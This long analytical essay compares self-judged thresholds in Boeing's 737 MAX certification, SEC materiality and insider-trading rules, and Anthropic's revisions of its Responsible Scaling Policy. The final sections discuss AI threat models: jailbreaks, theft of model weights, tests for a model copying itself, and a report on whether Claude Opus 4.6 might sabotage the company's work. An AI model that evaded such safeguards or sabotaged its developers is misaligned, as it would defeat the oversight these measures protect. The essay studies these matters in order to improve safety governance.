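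The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training and was the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it expects to be caught every time. The settlement also required Boeing to pay about $2.3 billion in compensation to airlines and victims' families, and by January 2020 Boeing put the total cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, about 78 times the saving. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes. But the staff who worried about losing Level B could see what that would cost, while the much larger cost of a crash seemed remote. The Department of Justice later determined that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme.

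### The crew-alerting deadline

A separate exception covered the MAX's cockpit alerts, which were later the subject of a second test. Modern standards require a system that gets pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and that prevents inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had systems that help pilots decide which fault to deal with first, but the 737 did not. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing acknowledged that the MAX's alerts would not comply with the latest rule. It proposed seeking an exception on the ground that compliance was impractical, and asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story".

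Part of that cost was training. Boeing told the FAA that a modern alerting system would greatly affect the level of training pilots needed to move from the older 737s. Boeing thus used the expense of crossing one threshold to argue for relaxing the other. The FAA granted the exception. Some experts think a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the act, the FAA could not certify an airliner without modern crew alerting after two years. The deadline did not affect the MAX versions already in service, but Boeing was still seeking approval for the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and neither was ready as the deadline approached.

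Boeing argued that pilots who moved between MAX versions would be safer if the alerts were the same in all of them, and warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption because they saw the deadline as a safety reform that Congress had passed in response to the crashes, and because Boeing had known the date for two years. In December 2022, days before the deadline, Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 act.

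In return, Congress required two improvements across the MAX family: a calculated angle-of-attack reading to check against the physical sensors, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly built aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines must retrofit existing aircraft within three years of that certification. At the end of 2025, the FAA had not certified the MAX 7 or the MAX 10, so neither period had begun.

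The exemption was more defensible than a concession to the later business case, although its timing makes it look like one. Congress was not selling aircraft, consistency between cockpits matters for safety, and the retrofits address the kind of sensor fault that began both crashes. They also cover hundreds of aircraft that the original deadline would not have affected. A fixed date for the retrofits would have been better, because the current arrangement lets delays to one aircraft postpone repairs to all the others. The consistency argument can also be reused indefinitely. Boeing used it to obtain the original exception, and every 737 delivered with the old alerts gives airlines another reason to want the next one to match.

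## Securities law: materiality judgments and prearranged trading plans

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX, without admitting or denying them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed American companies tell their shareholders, brought the charges. The FAA had considered how far the MAX differed from an earlier aircraft, but securities law is concerned with *materiality*, which a fact has if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. There is no set percentage that makes a fact material, and the company with the bad news is usually the first to judge whether it is.

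### The reasonable investor

The test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A shareholder complained that important facts were missing from the documents asking TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of the company's assets to its largest investor. A lower court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this threshold too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would bury their shareholders in trivial information. It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. In the Court's other wording, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Read literally, the EU AI Act's definition of a substantial modification has much the same weakness as the lower court's test.

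The materiality of events that may never happen is harder to judge. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied three times in public that it was holding merger talks. After it announced the merger, shareholders who had already sold their stock sued. Some lower courts had followed a simple rule that merger talks became material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company.

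Suppose a share trades at $30 and a buyer may offer $45. If the chance of a deal is 10%, the talks are worth $0.1 \times 15 = 1.5$ dollars a share, or 5% of the price. If the chance is 60%, they are worth $9, or 30%. The Court did not say how large this product must be to be material. It accepted that a bright line would be easier to follow, but thought that a rule treating any single fact as always decisive would cover too much or too little.

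A company doesn't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless some other rule creates a duty to disclose. Companies have such duties when they file annual and quarterly reports, when they offer shares, and when certain events occur that they must report promptly. Insiders who know a material fact must disclose it or refrain from trading. A discovery inside a company can therefore be material for months before the company has to disclose it.

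### A 4% error that hides a loss

Accountants long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts was immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as executives taking company money for themselves. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff accepted the 5% figure as a first step but found no basis in law or in the accounting literature for relying on it alone. The bulletin is not a formal rule, but it describes how the staff apply the law.

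An invented company shows the problem.

| | True figure | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $104 million |
| Costs | $102 million | $102 million |
| Result | Loss of $2 million | Profit of $2 million |

The error is 4% of revenue, so it passes the rule of thumb, but it is also twice the size of the true loss, which it turns into a profit. The bulletin lists nine circumstances in which a small error may well be material, and this is one of them. The error could easily involve others on the list, such as keeping the company within the terms of a loan or earning its managers a bonus.

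The bulletin's example is a 4% overstatement of net income, equal to two cents a share. An error of that size can still matter because it can hide a company's failure to meet analysts' expectations. This would happen if analysts expected 51 cents a share and the company earned 50 but reported 52. The error can't turn a loss into a profit, because a loss changed by 4% is still a loss.

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to statistics in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx got about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy, and it had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that such reports could not be material until there were enough to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, partly because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, and investors may reasonably do the same. By the same reasoning, a few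 uneasy comments from expert testers, like those OpenAI overrode in April 2025, could be material to a company that depended on the product.

### Gaming the line or judging one's own case

The main argument against a fixed threshold is that people adjust their behaviour to stay under it. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as immaterial. The SEC staff responded by counting intent towards materiality, because managers who manipulate the accounts to stay just under a threshold presumably believe that the amounts matter to investors. Deliberate errors can also violate the separate law requiring accurate books, even if they are immaterial, and an auditor who finds such a violation must make sure the company's audit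 committee knows about it.

To address netting and splitting, the bulletin also requires a company to consider each error on its own before adding them together. A material overstatement of revenue therefore remains material even if an equal overstatement of costs leaves profit unchanged. The EU's thresholds for bank models, by contrast, apply to a net total.

For errors that build up over time, a 2006 bulletin requires companies to measure both the current year's error and the accumulated total. If a company with steady annual earnings of $25 million overstates its inventory by a further $1 million every year, each year's error is only 4% of earnings. After five years, though, the balance sheet is wrong by $5 million, or 20% of a year's earnings. A bank that cuts its risk-weighted assets by 4.9% at a time faces no equivalent test.

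The argument for a fixed line is that whoever applies the standard often has a stake in the answer. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, declined to set a general formula because it thought only people with all the facts could judge materiality properly. In practice those people are the company's managers and an auditor the company pays.

*The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson) examines how managers use this freedom. When the SEC's staff doubt a company's treatment of an error, they may write to the company to ask for its reasoning, and they later publish the correspondence. The study covers responses to 108 such letters about errors disclosed between 2009 and 2015. Most of the companies had called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings. In about half of the responses, the error reached at least 23.7%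 of earnings in some period. About 40% of the responses conceded that at least one of the nine circumstances applied but concluded that the error was immaterial.

Managers often argued that earnings had been unusually low in the period, which makes any error look large. This is reasonable for a company that barely broke even, and it fits about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%. But when Acito and colleagues compared earnings with those of other periods, they found 17 to 26% of these claims suspect, and the SEC had challenged none of them. It challenged only about 16% of the responses on any ground.

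The SEC's staff tend to ask about hard cases, so the sample doesn't represent all errors. Most managers openly reported the large percentages, and Acito and colleagues found little evidence of strategic manipulation and consider the SEC's deference defensible. Still, the 5% figure seems to constrain managers less than audit firms' manuals suggest.

The 1999 bulletin was meant to stop companies from dismissing small errors too easily, but it also gave them arguments for dismissing large ones. In *Assessing Materiality*, a statement he issued as the SEC's acting chief accountant, Munter (2022) warned that companies often cited the circumstances of an error to argue that it did not matter despite its size. He thought this argument became harder to justify as the error grew.

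A numerical threshold could be used only to establish that an error is material. An error above, say, 10% of average earnings over three years would be material automatically, while a smaller one would still need judgment. Averaging would keep most companies with one bad year from crossing the threshold just because earnings were low that year. Managers could still aim for an error of 9.9%, but they would gain little because it could still be judged material.

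### Big and little restatements

A company that finds a material error in its past accounts has to reissue them and promptly tell the market that investors should no longer rely on the old ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to the past accounts, but correcting it all at once would distort the current year's accounts, the company can make a "little r" restatement, which revises the old figures in its next regular report. This doesn't require a separate warning to investors, so the judgment about materiality largely determines how many people notice the error.

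According to Munter, little r restatements, the quieter kind, rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Some people attribute this to better internal controls, which catch errors while they are small. The total number of restatements also fell every year from 2013 to 2020, which fits that explanation.

The trend later reversed. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, summarises a study of 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022, of which 4,441 were little r. Big R restatements fell from 28% to 18% of the total in the first seven years, then rose to 38% in 2022. Munter made his statement that year, but the study did not establish whether the rise was a new trend or a temporary disruption. Totals have since fallen again. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements of both kinds in 2025, down from 477 the year before.

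Munter was concerned that some analyses seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial. Companies told his staff that investors did not use the affected part of the accounts, or that other companies had made the same mistake. He found neither argument persuasive. The first could excuse nearly any error in old accounts, and an error that many companies share can still mislead their investors. He also listed what might bias the people making the judgment, including a fall in the share price, lawsuits and the *clawback* of executives' pay, in which a company recovers bonuses it paid on the basis of wrong figures.

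### Pay and the choice of label

Many companies once had clawback policies that applied to Big R restatements but not to little r ones. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, used this difference to test whether managers' pay affected which label a company used. She classed a little r restatement as suspect if the error met at least one of the usual criteria for materiality, and 29% of little r restatements did. Suspect restatements were 15 to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback for reporting a Big R restatement. The effect was strongest when the policy allowed recovery without any misconduct and when the correction greatly reduced past income.

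Meeting one criterion does not prove that an error is material, since the law requires a judgment about all the circumstances. Companies that adopt clawbacks may also differ from others in ways that affect their accounts. But investors seem to have taken the suspect revisions seriously. In an earlier version of the study, which Thompson described in *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), share prices fell more over the month of a suspect revision than over the month of an ordinary one, though not detectably more over the first three days. Once she accounted for how many criteria an error met, the market's response to a material revision was about the same as its response to a full restatement, so reporting the error as a revision seems to have delayed the market's response rather than prevented it.

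*Where are the Clawbacks?* (Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson, 2020) found that companies almost never recovered pay, despite thousands of restatements between 2004 and 2019. This makes it a little surprising that clawbacks had any effect. Executives may have feared them anyway, or clawbacks may have been rare partly because managers avoided the label that would have triggered them.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to recover excess incentive pay after either kind of restatement, even if nobody was at fault. According to the legal news site Mondaq, SEC economists expected that including little r restatements would weaken the incentive to choose that label. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, objected that the rule was too broad and that boards should be free to decide when recovering pay made sense for shareholders. Her point about cost is reasonable,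 since recovering a small bonus could cost more than the bonus. But a board with that freedom would face the same pressures as the managers who choose the label.

The clawback rule removes one reason for preferring the little r label, but a full restatement still brings a public warning and often a fall in the share price. A company can also correct a small error with a *catch-up adjustment*, which puts the whole correction into the current year's figures. The rule doesn't apply if the error is immaterial to both the past and current accounts, so some of the pressure may shift to judging errors immaterial to both.

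Clawbacks remain rare. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) reports that 235 companies flagged an error correction in their annual reports in 2025, and that companies invoked their clawback policies in eight cases, up from two in 2024. Many corrections don't affect the figures on which bonuses depend, so the low number of clawbacks alone isn't evidence of evasion. The share of companies reporting that they had analysed whether to recover pay rose from 18% to 38%.

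A change of auditor seems to help uncover errors. The PCAOB, the board that oversees American auditors, found in *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* that an average of 29% of companies with Big R restatements had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. This may be because a new auditor has no earlier approval of its own to defend, but the figures can't establish that, since companies in trouble may also be more likely to lose their auditors.

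### A clock that the company starts

Under a rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Suppose a company finds intruders in its systems on 4 March, investigates, and concludes on Monday 1 April that the incident is material. It can meet the deadline by disclosing the incident on Friday 5 April, more than a month after finding the intruders.

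The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. When the SEC adopted the rule, its examples of unreasonable delay included a board committee putting off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, and a company responding to an incident by rewriting its procedures to give itself longer to assess severity. The second example directly prohibits moving a threshold once the company can foresee the result. None of the regimes for devices, AI systems or bank models has such an explicit ban.

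There are good reasons not to start the clock at discovery. Companies find minor intrusions all the time, first estimates are often wrong, and a public announcement may help an attacker who is still inside the system. The rule also allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Under European privacy law, by contrast, the clock starts when a company becomes aware of a breach of personal data. The company then generally has 72 hours to report the breach to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and can supply further details later.

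A company could notify the regulator privately when it discovers an event and notify the public once it has judged whether the event is material, which would combine the advantages of both kinds of notice. The private notice would give the regulator a dated record for judging whether the company took too long. The equivalent for AI would be for a developer to give notice when a test first suggests that a model has a dangerous capability, before deciding what the result means.

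### Selling shares by prior arrangement

Executives receive much of their pay in shares and reasonably want to sell some of them. But they learn important news before the public does, and trading while aware of material nonpublic information is illegal. The SEC addressed this problem in the early 2000s with Rule 10b5-1. An executive who has no such information can write a plan that fixes the amount, price and dates of future sales, or a formula for them, and a broker carries it out. If the executive later learns bad news, the sales can still go ahead, and the plan is a defence against a charge of insider trading.

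Prearranged trading plans are close to a textbook case of precommitment, but the original rule did not require executives to wait between adopting a plan and selling, and it let them cancel sales at any time, even after they had learned material news.

The right to cancel a plan was valuable to executives with inside information. Suppose an executive has a plan to sell 10,000 shares on the first of each month, and the share price is $50. In late March she learns that a product has failed and that the price will probably drop to $40. She lets the April sale go ahead and avoids a loss of $100,000. If she learns instead of a takeover at $60, she cancels the sale and gains $100,000. Cancelling is not a trade, so the ban on insider trading does not cover it. An executive with several plans on different schedules could gain even more by cancelling whichever ones had become unfavourable.

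### The record of 20,595 plans

The public knew little about how executives used these plans. Executives had to report a plan's adoption date only when they sold restricted shares, and from 2016 to 2019, 99% of them sent the form by post. The SEC kept the paper copies in a reading room for 90 days and then destroyed them. *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of these forms to study 20,595 plans by 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies from January 2016 to May 2020, with sales worth $105.3 billion.

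The median gap between adopting a plan and the first sale was 76 days. In 14% of plans the gap was less than 30 days, and in 1% the executive sold on the day the plan was adopted. The study measured how each company's shares performed against the rest of its industry over the six months after the first sale. A negative figure means the executive sold before the shares underperformed the industry.

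| First sale | Return against the industry over six months |
|---|---|
| Less than 30 days after adoption | −2.5% |
| 30 to 60 days after adoption | −1.5% |
| More than 60 days after adoption | No sign of avoided losses |
| Plan with a single trade and a short gap | −4% |
| Before the next earnings announcement | −2% to −3% |

Almost half of the plans contained only one trade. Sales under these plans avoided losses no matter how long after adoption they took place, while sales under plans with several trades avoided losses only when the first came within 30 days of adoption. In 38% of the plans adopted within 90 days of an earnings announcement, the executive sold before the announcement, when senior managers often have a fair idea of the results.

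The sums were modest for a typical executive. The median trade in the plans with the shortest gaps was $573,000, and 2.5% of that is about $14,000. But the 2.5% is an average across honest and dishonest sellers. If only one in ten of these sales exploited inside knowledge and the rest matched the industry, the sales that exploited it would have avoided losses of about 25% on average.

The law firm Davis Polk points out that SEC enforcement had never uncovered a wide pattern of such abuse. This objection has some merit, since the study shows a pattern in prices but doesn't prove abuse by any one executive. But the SEC would have struggled to find a pattern in paper forms that it destroyed after three months.

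In one flagrant case, a jury in June 2024 convicted Terren Peizer, the executive chairman of the health company Ontrak, of insider trading through prearranged trading plans. He adopted one plan in August 2021, about an hour after learning that Ontrak would probably lose its largest customer, and began selling on the next trading day. Ontrak announced the loss six days after he adopted the plan, and its shares fell by more than 44%. Prosecutors said he avoided more than $12.5 million in losses across two plans.

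### The 2022 reforms

In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions for using a trading plan as a defence. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Requires Related Disclosures*, directors and officers now can't make their first sale until 90 days after they adopt the plan or two business days after the company reports its results for the quarter in which they adopted it, whichever is later. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to Rule 10b5-1 and Related Disclosure Requirements* adds that the wait can't exceed 120 days. Other employees wait 30 days, and companies trading in their own shares don't have to wait.

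An officer who adopts a plan on 2 January can therefore sell on 2 May, even if the company doesn't report its first-quarter results until 8 May. This matters little, because the quarter had barely begun when the officer adopted the plan. The officer might well have known the previous quarter's results, but the company would have published those by March.

The SEC also restricted the use of several plans at once. According to NASPP, an association for people who manage employee share plans, a second plan can start trading only after the first has ended and the waiting period has passed. Insiders may have only one single-trade plan in any 12-month period, with an exception for shares sold to pay tax on share awards. The evidence supports a stricter limit on single-trade plans, which Larcker and colleagues had recommended banning.

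Directors and officers must now certify, when they adopt a plan, that they are not aware of any material nonpublic information and are adopting the plan in good faith. Everyone who uses a plan must also continue to act in good faith with respect to it. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Strengthens Investor Protections Against Insider Trading* notes that this is the only new condition that also applies to companies. An executive who times the release of news to benefit an upcoming sale could lose the defence, even if the executive adopted the plan in good faith.

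The rule on changing a trading plan is the most useful part for anyone designing a threshold. Hunton's *SEC Unanimously Approves New 10b5-1 Plan Conditions and Expands Required Disclosures* explains that altering the amount, price or timing of the trades ends the old plan and starts a new one, with a new waiting period. Cancelling a single trade can count as such a change, but moving the shares to a different broker does not. The SEC refuses to set a bright line for materiality but set one here, probably because only a few kinds of change to a trading plan matter, whereas a company can receive important news of any kind.

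An AI developer could apply the same idea to its safety thresholds by letting a looser limit take effect only after 120 days. OpenAI made major updates to GPT-4o about once every 73 days. At that pace, the developer would have to decide on the update that prompted the change while the old limit still applied. It could still loosen the limit if that turned out to be a good idea, but rushing the change would not help a particular launch. Emergencies would need an exception, and the delay should not apply to tighter limits.

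Executives can still cancel a whole plan after learning good news. They then can't sell under a new plan for several months, and the company has to disclose the cancellation in its next quarterly report. Repeated cancellations also look bad, given the duty of good faith. These are real deterrents, but an executive who expects a takeover next month would gladly accept them.

In plans with several trades, the largest losses followed first sales made within 60 days of adopting the plan. The waiting period now rules out such early sales for directors and officers who want the defence. This does not show whether informed selling has stopped or moved elsewhere, because executives can still sell outside a plan if they forgo its protection, and those who learn of trouble early enough can wait 90 days. Since April 2023, they have had to mark planned sales on the forms that report their trades and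 file electronically the notices they used to send by post. Researchers can therefore repeat the 2021 comparison on sales after the reform. They should also examine unplanned sales, since a fall in avoided losses within plans would be less reassuring if losses avoided outside them had risen.

### AI systems and their investors

Listed companies that build or use AI must judge changes to their systems by the same materiality standard as other news. If a retrained model becomes less accurate and large customers leave, the change is probably material, but a dangerous new ability may not be. Suppose a company worth $50 billion finds that its model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would bankrupt the company. The expected cost to shareholders is $5 million a year, or 0.01% of the company's value. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so this figure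 stays the same however much the disaster harms others. The materiality standard can still lead companies to disclose safety information, as it may in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, but only to the extent that the risk matters to investors.

The SEC has already acted against companies that described their AI falsely. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders. According to the SEC, Presto did not disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in its early units. When Presto later introduced its own version, it claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, although most orders still needed human help. A change of supplier under the same product name resembles the unannounced model changes that Abraham and Bucknall documented, but in this case the SEC could intervene because Presto was a listed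 company and had made statements to investors.

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which cannot make rules, recommended guidance on AI disclosure that would have companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their business. The definition would give investors something like a baseline, because a company that later changed what it counted as AI would have to say so. The materiality condition leaves each company to decide when an effect is large enough to report.

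More recently, the head of SEC enforcement said the agency's lawyers were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. The SEC is also moving towards broad standards rather than detailed rules in other areas. Its November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would make the rules on reporting executives' pay more "principles-based" to reduce the burden on companies. Detailed rules on AI would run against that trend, so companies will probably keep deciding for themselves which model changes their investors need to know about.

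## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: commitments made in 2023 and revised through 2026

A dangerous new ability in an AI model may be immaterial to shareholders but matter a great deal to everyone else. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a policy for handling such abilities. It promised to stop training more capable models, or to hold back finished ones, whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times and dropped the promise to pause.

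### Safety levels and the pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into *AI safety levels* (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths. It would also reach ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Models that could meet either criterion after further training also qualified, as long as that training cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic included this condition because a thief could cheaply train away a model's refusals.

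Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals and other non-state groups could steal the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and they had to fail. If a test showed that a model was near ASL-3 and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If it found the tests too cautious, it could resume with new ones after formally updating the policy. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

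Anthropic measured risk against a world without other advanced AI, and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, when it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. But the board could change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Only concern for its reputation kept Anthropic from changing the policy, so the policy was closer to a resolution than a precommitment by Elster's early test.

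### The compute trigger

Anthropic promised to test for ASL-3 abilities whenever *effective compute* rose fourfold, even during a training run. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed without recent improvements in training methods. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements made after training, such as better tools. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous.

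Suppose the last model Anthropic tested took $10^{25}$ operations to train and fell just short of the warning level. The next training run will use $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, spread evenly over 90 days, with methods twice as efficient as before. Its effective compute will be

$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{25}) = 6 \times 10^{25},$$

or six times that of the tested model. The raw computation only triples, so a fourfold trigger based on raw computation would never fire. Effective compute reaches the fourfold mark on day 60, and Anthropic has to test the unfinished model. If the buffer really is sixfold, the model can't reach the dangerous level before day 90, which leaves 30 days for testing while training continues.

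But if the buffer is only threefold, the model becomes dangerous on day 45, more than two weeks before the test. The fourfold trigger is easy to check, but it offers little protection unless somebody has established how large the buffer is.

### October 2024: a late test and a longer interval

Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year on its page of policy updates. Its most recent tests finished three days late. In one domain it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses added much risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them.

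Anthropic then changed the rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) contains the new text, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives most of the reasons.

| Rule in 2023 | Rule from October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Test after a fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements made since training | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
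| Tests give a warning with a sixfold buffer | Informal estimates of how further progress will affect a model's abilities | Nobody could predict the size of the buffer with confidence |
| Success at half of the autonomy tasks leads to ASL-3 | Ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours leads to more tests and faster preparation | Abilities at the original level would not need ASL-3 safeguards |

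At the time, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 and it was still building the safeguards for ASL-3. It is a good sign that the revision came before any model had made it necessary. Anthropic had also learned something about its tests. But a short grace period would have dealt with a three-day delay, and a buffer that can't be measured is a reason to test more often, whereas Anthropic halved the minimum number of tests per year. For the autonomy threshold, the changelog cites a changed view of the danger but no finding behind it. Anthropic describes the original threshold as an attempt to have something in place while it learned more, which makes this change easier to accept than if it had presented the threshold as settled.

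The same revision made one important part of the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic also compared each new model with the last one that had gone through full testing, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a test. Europe's rules for bank models have no such cumulative check.

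Anthropic left another change out of its list of the most notable changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the company broadened the emergency exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. In hindsight, this change mattered far more than the one to the testing interval, because the commitment to pause now depended partly on what other companies did.

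### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining a complete level in advance added needless complexity. The revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, and split the threshold for automating AI research in two.

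Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that when the company launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier that year, it expected that models in the near future might need ASL-3 safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and announced that the model did not need ASL-4, a standard the company had not publicly defined. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

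That answer is only partly satisfying. Anthropic had by then described some abilities that would require more than ASL-3, but it had left the extra safeguards vague. The original promise would have fixed the next requirement before anyone knew which product it would delay. Anthropic loosened the rule by dropping that promise shortly before it would have applied, and justified the change as tidying the framework rather than citing any new finding about risk. The added thresholds count in the revision's favour.

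The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning exceptionally capable employees under a foreign government's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons. It said they were more likely to get that help through a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions, than through a stolen model, and that few employees could steal a model.

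Eight days later Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the safeguards but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that the standard no longer covered theft by any employee with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the change minor, but outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access.

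Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but the company could have made it in October 2024, when it last revised the list of attackers the standard covered. The change shows all four signs of rationalising: Anthropic cited no new evidence, had a model to launch, loosened the rule, and did so as the launch approached. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who later led the rewrite of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people had believed the standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorised access to the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but if so, Anthropic was changing a requirement that some people thought it could not meet.

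If Anthropic had been required to wait 120 days before using looser limits, as executives must before trading under a new plan, it could not have relied on this change until 11 September. It would have had to meet the old standard, delay Opus 4, or release the model while openly admitting the shortfall.

### What the ASL-3 threshold built

Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it never established that the model had crossed the threshold. The burden of proof it had adopted in October 2024 therefore had a practical effect. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic would presumably still not have activated the safeguards by then.

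Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards against both misuse and theft. The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to run the classifiers cheaply inside live products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and someone had to decide which customers deserved exemptions. Partner companies that offered Claude also had to apply the same rules. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made Claude as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

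He is less sure about security. The policy led to more work on protecting the model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which make it harder to copy a very large file unnoticed. But he worries that this drew attention away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort.

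Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, so he is not a neutral witness, and we can't compare Anthropic with how it would have acted without a policy. On the other hand, he described this policy's successes while arguing for replacing it. He also found that writing a public report on the safeguards changed later decisions. When colleagues proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next report.

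### Claude Opus 4.6 and the end of the pause commitment

It was harder to judge whether a model had crossed the next thresholds, and crossing them brought far more demanding requirements. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to develop a case identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

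On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, having promised such reports when it launched the previous model. This was a sensible response to doubt, because Anthropic did some of what crossing the threshold would have required without waiting to settle whether the model had crossed it.

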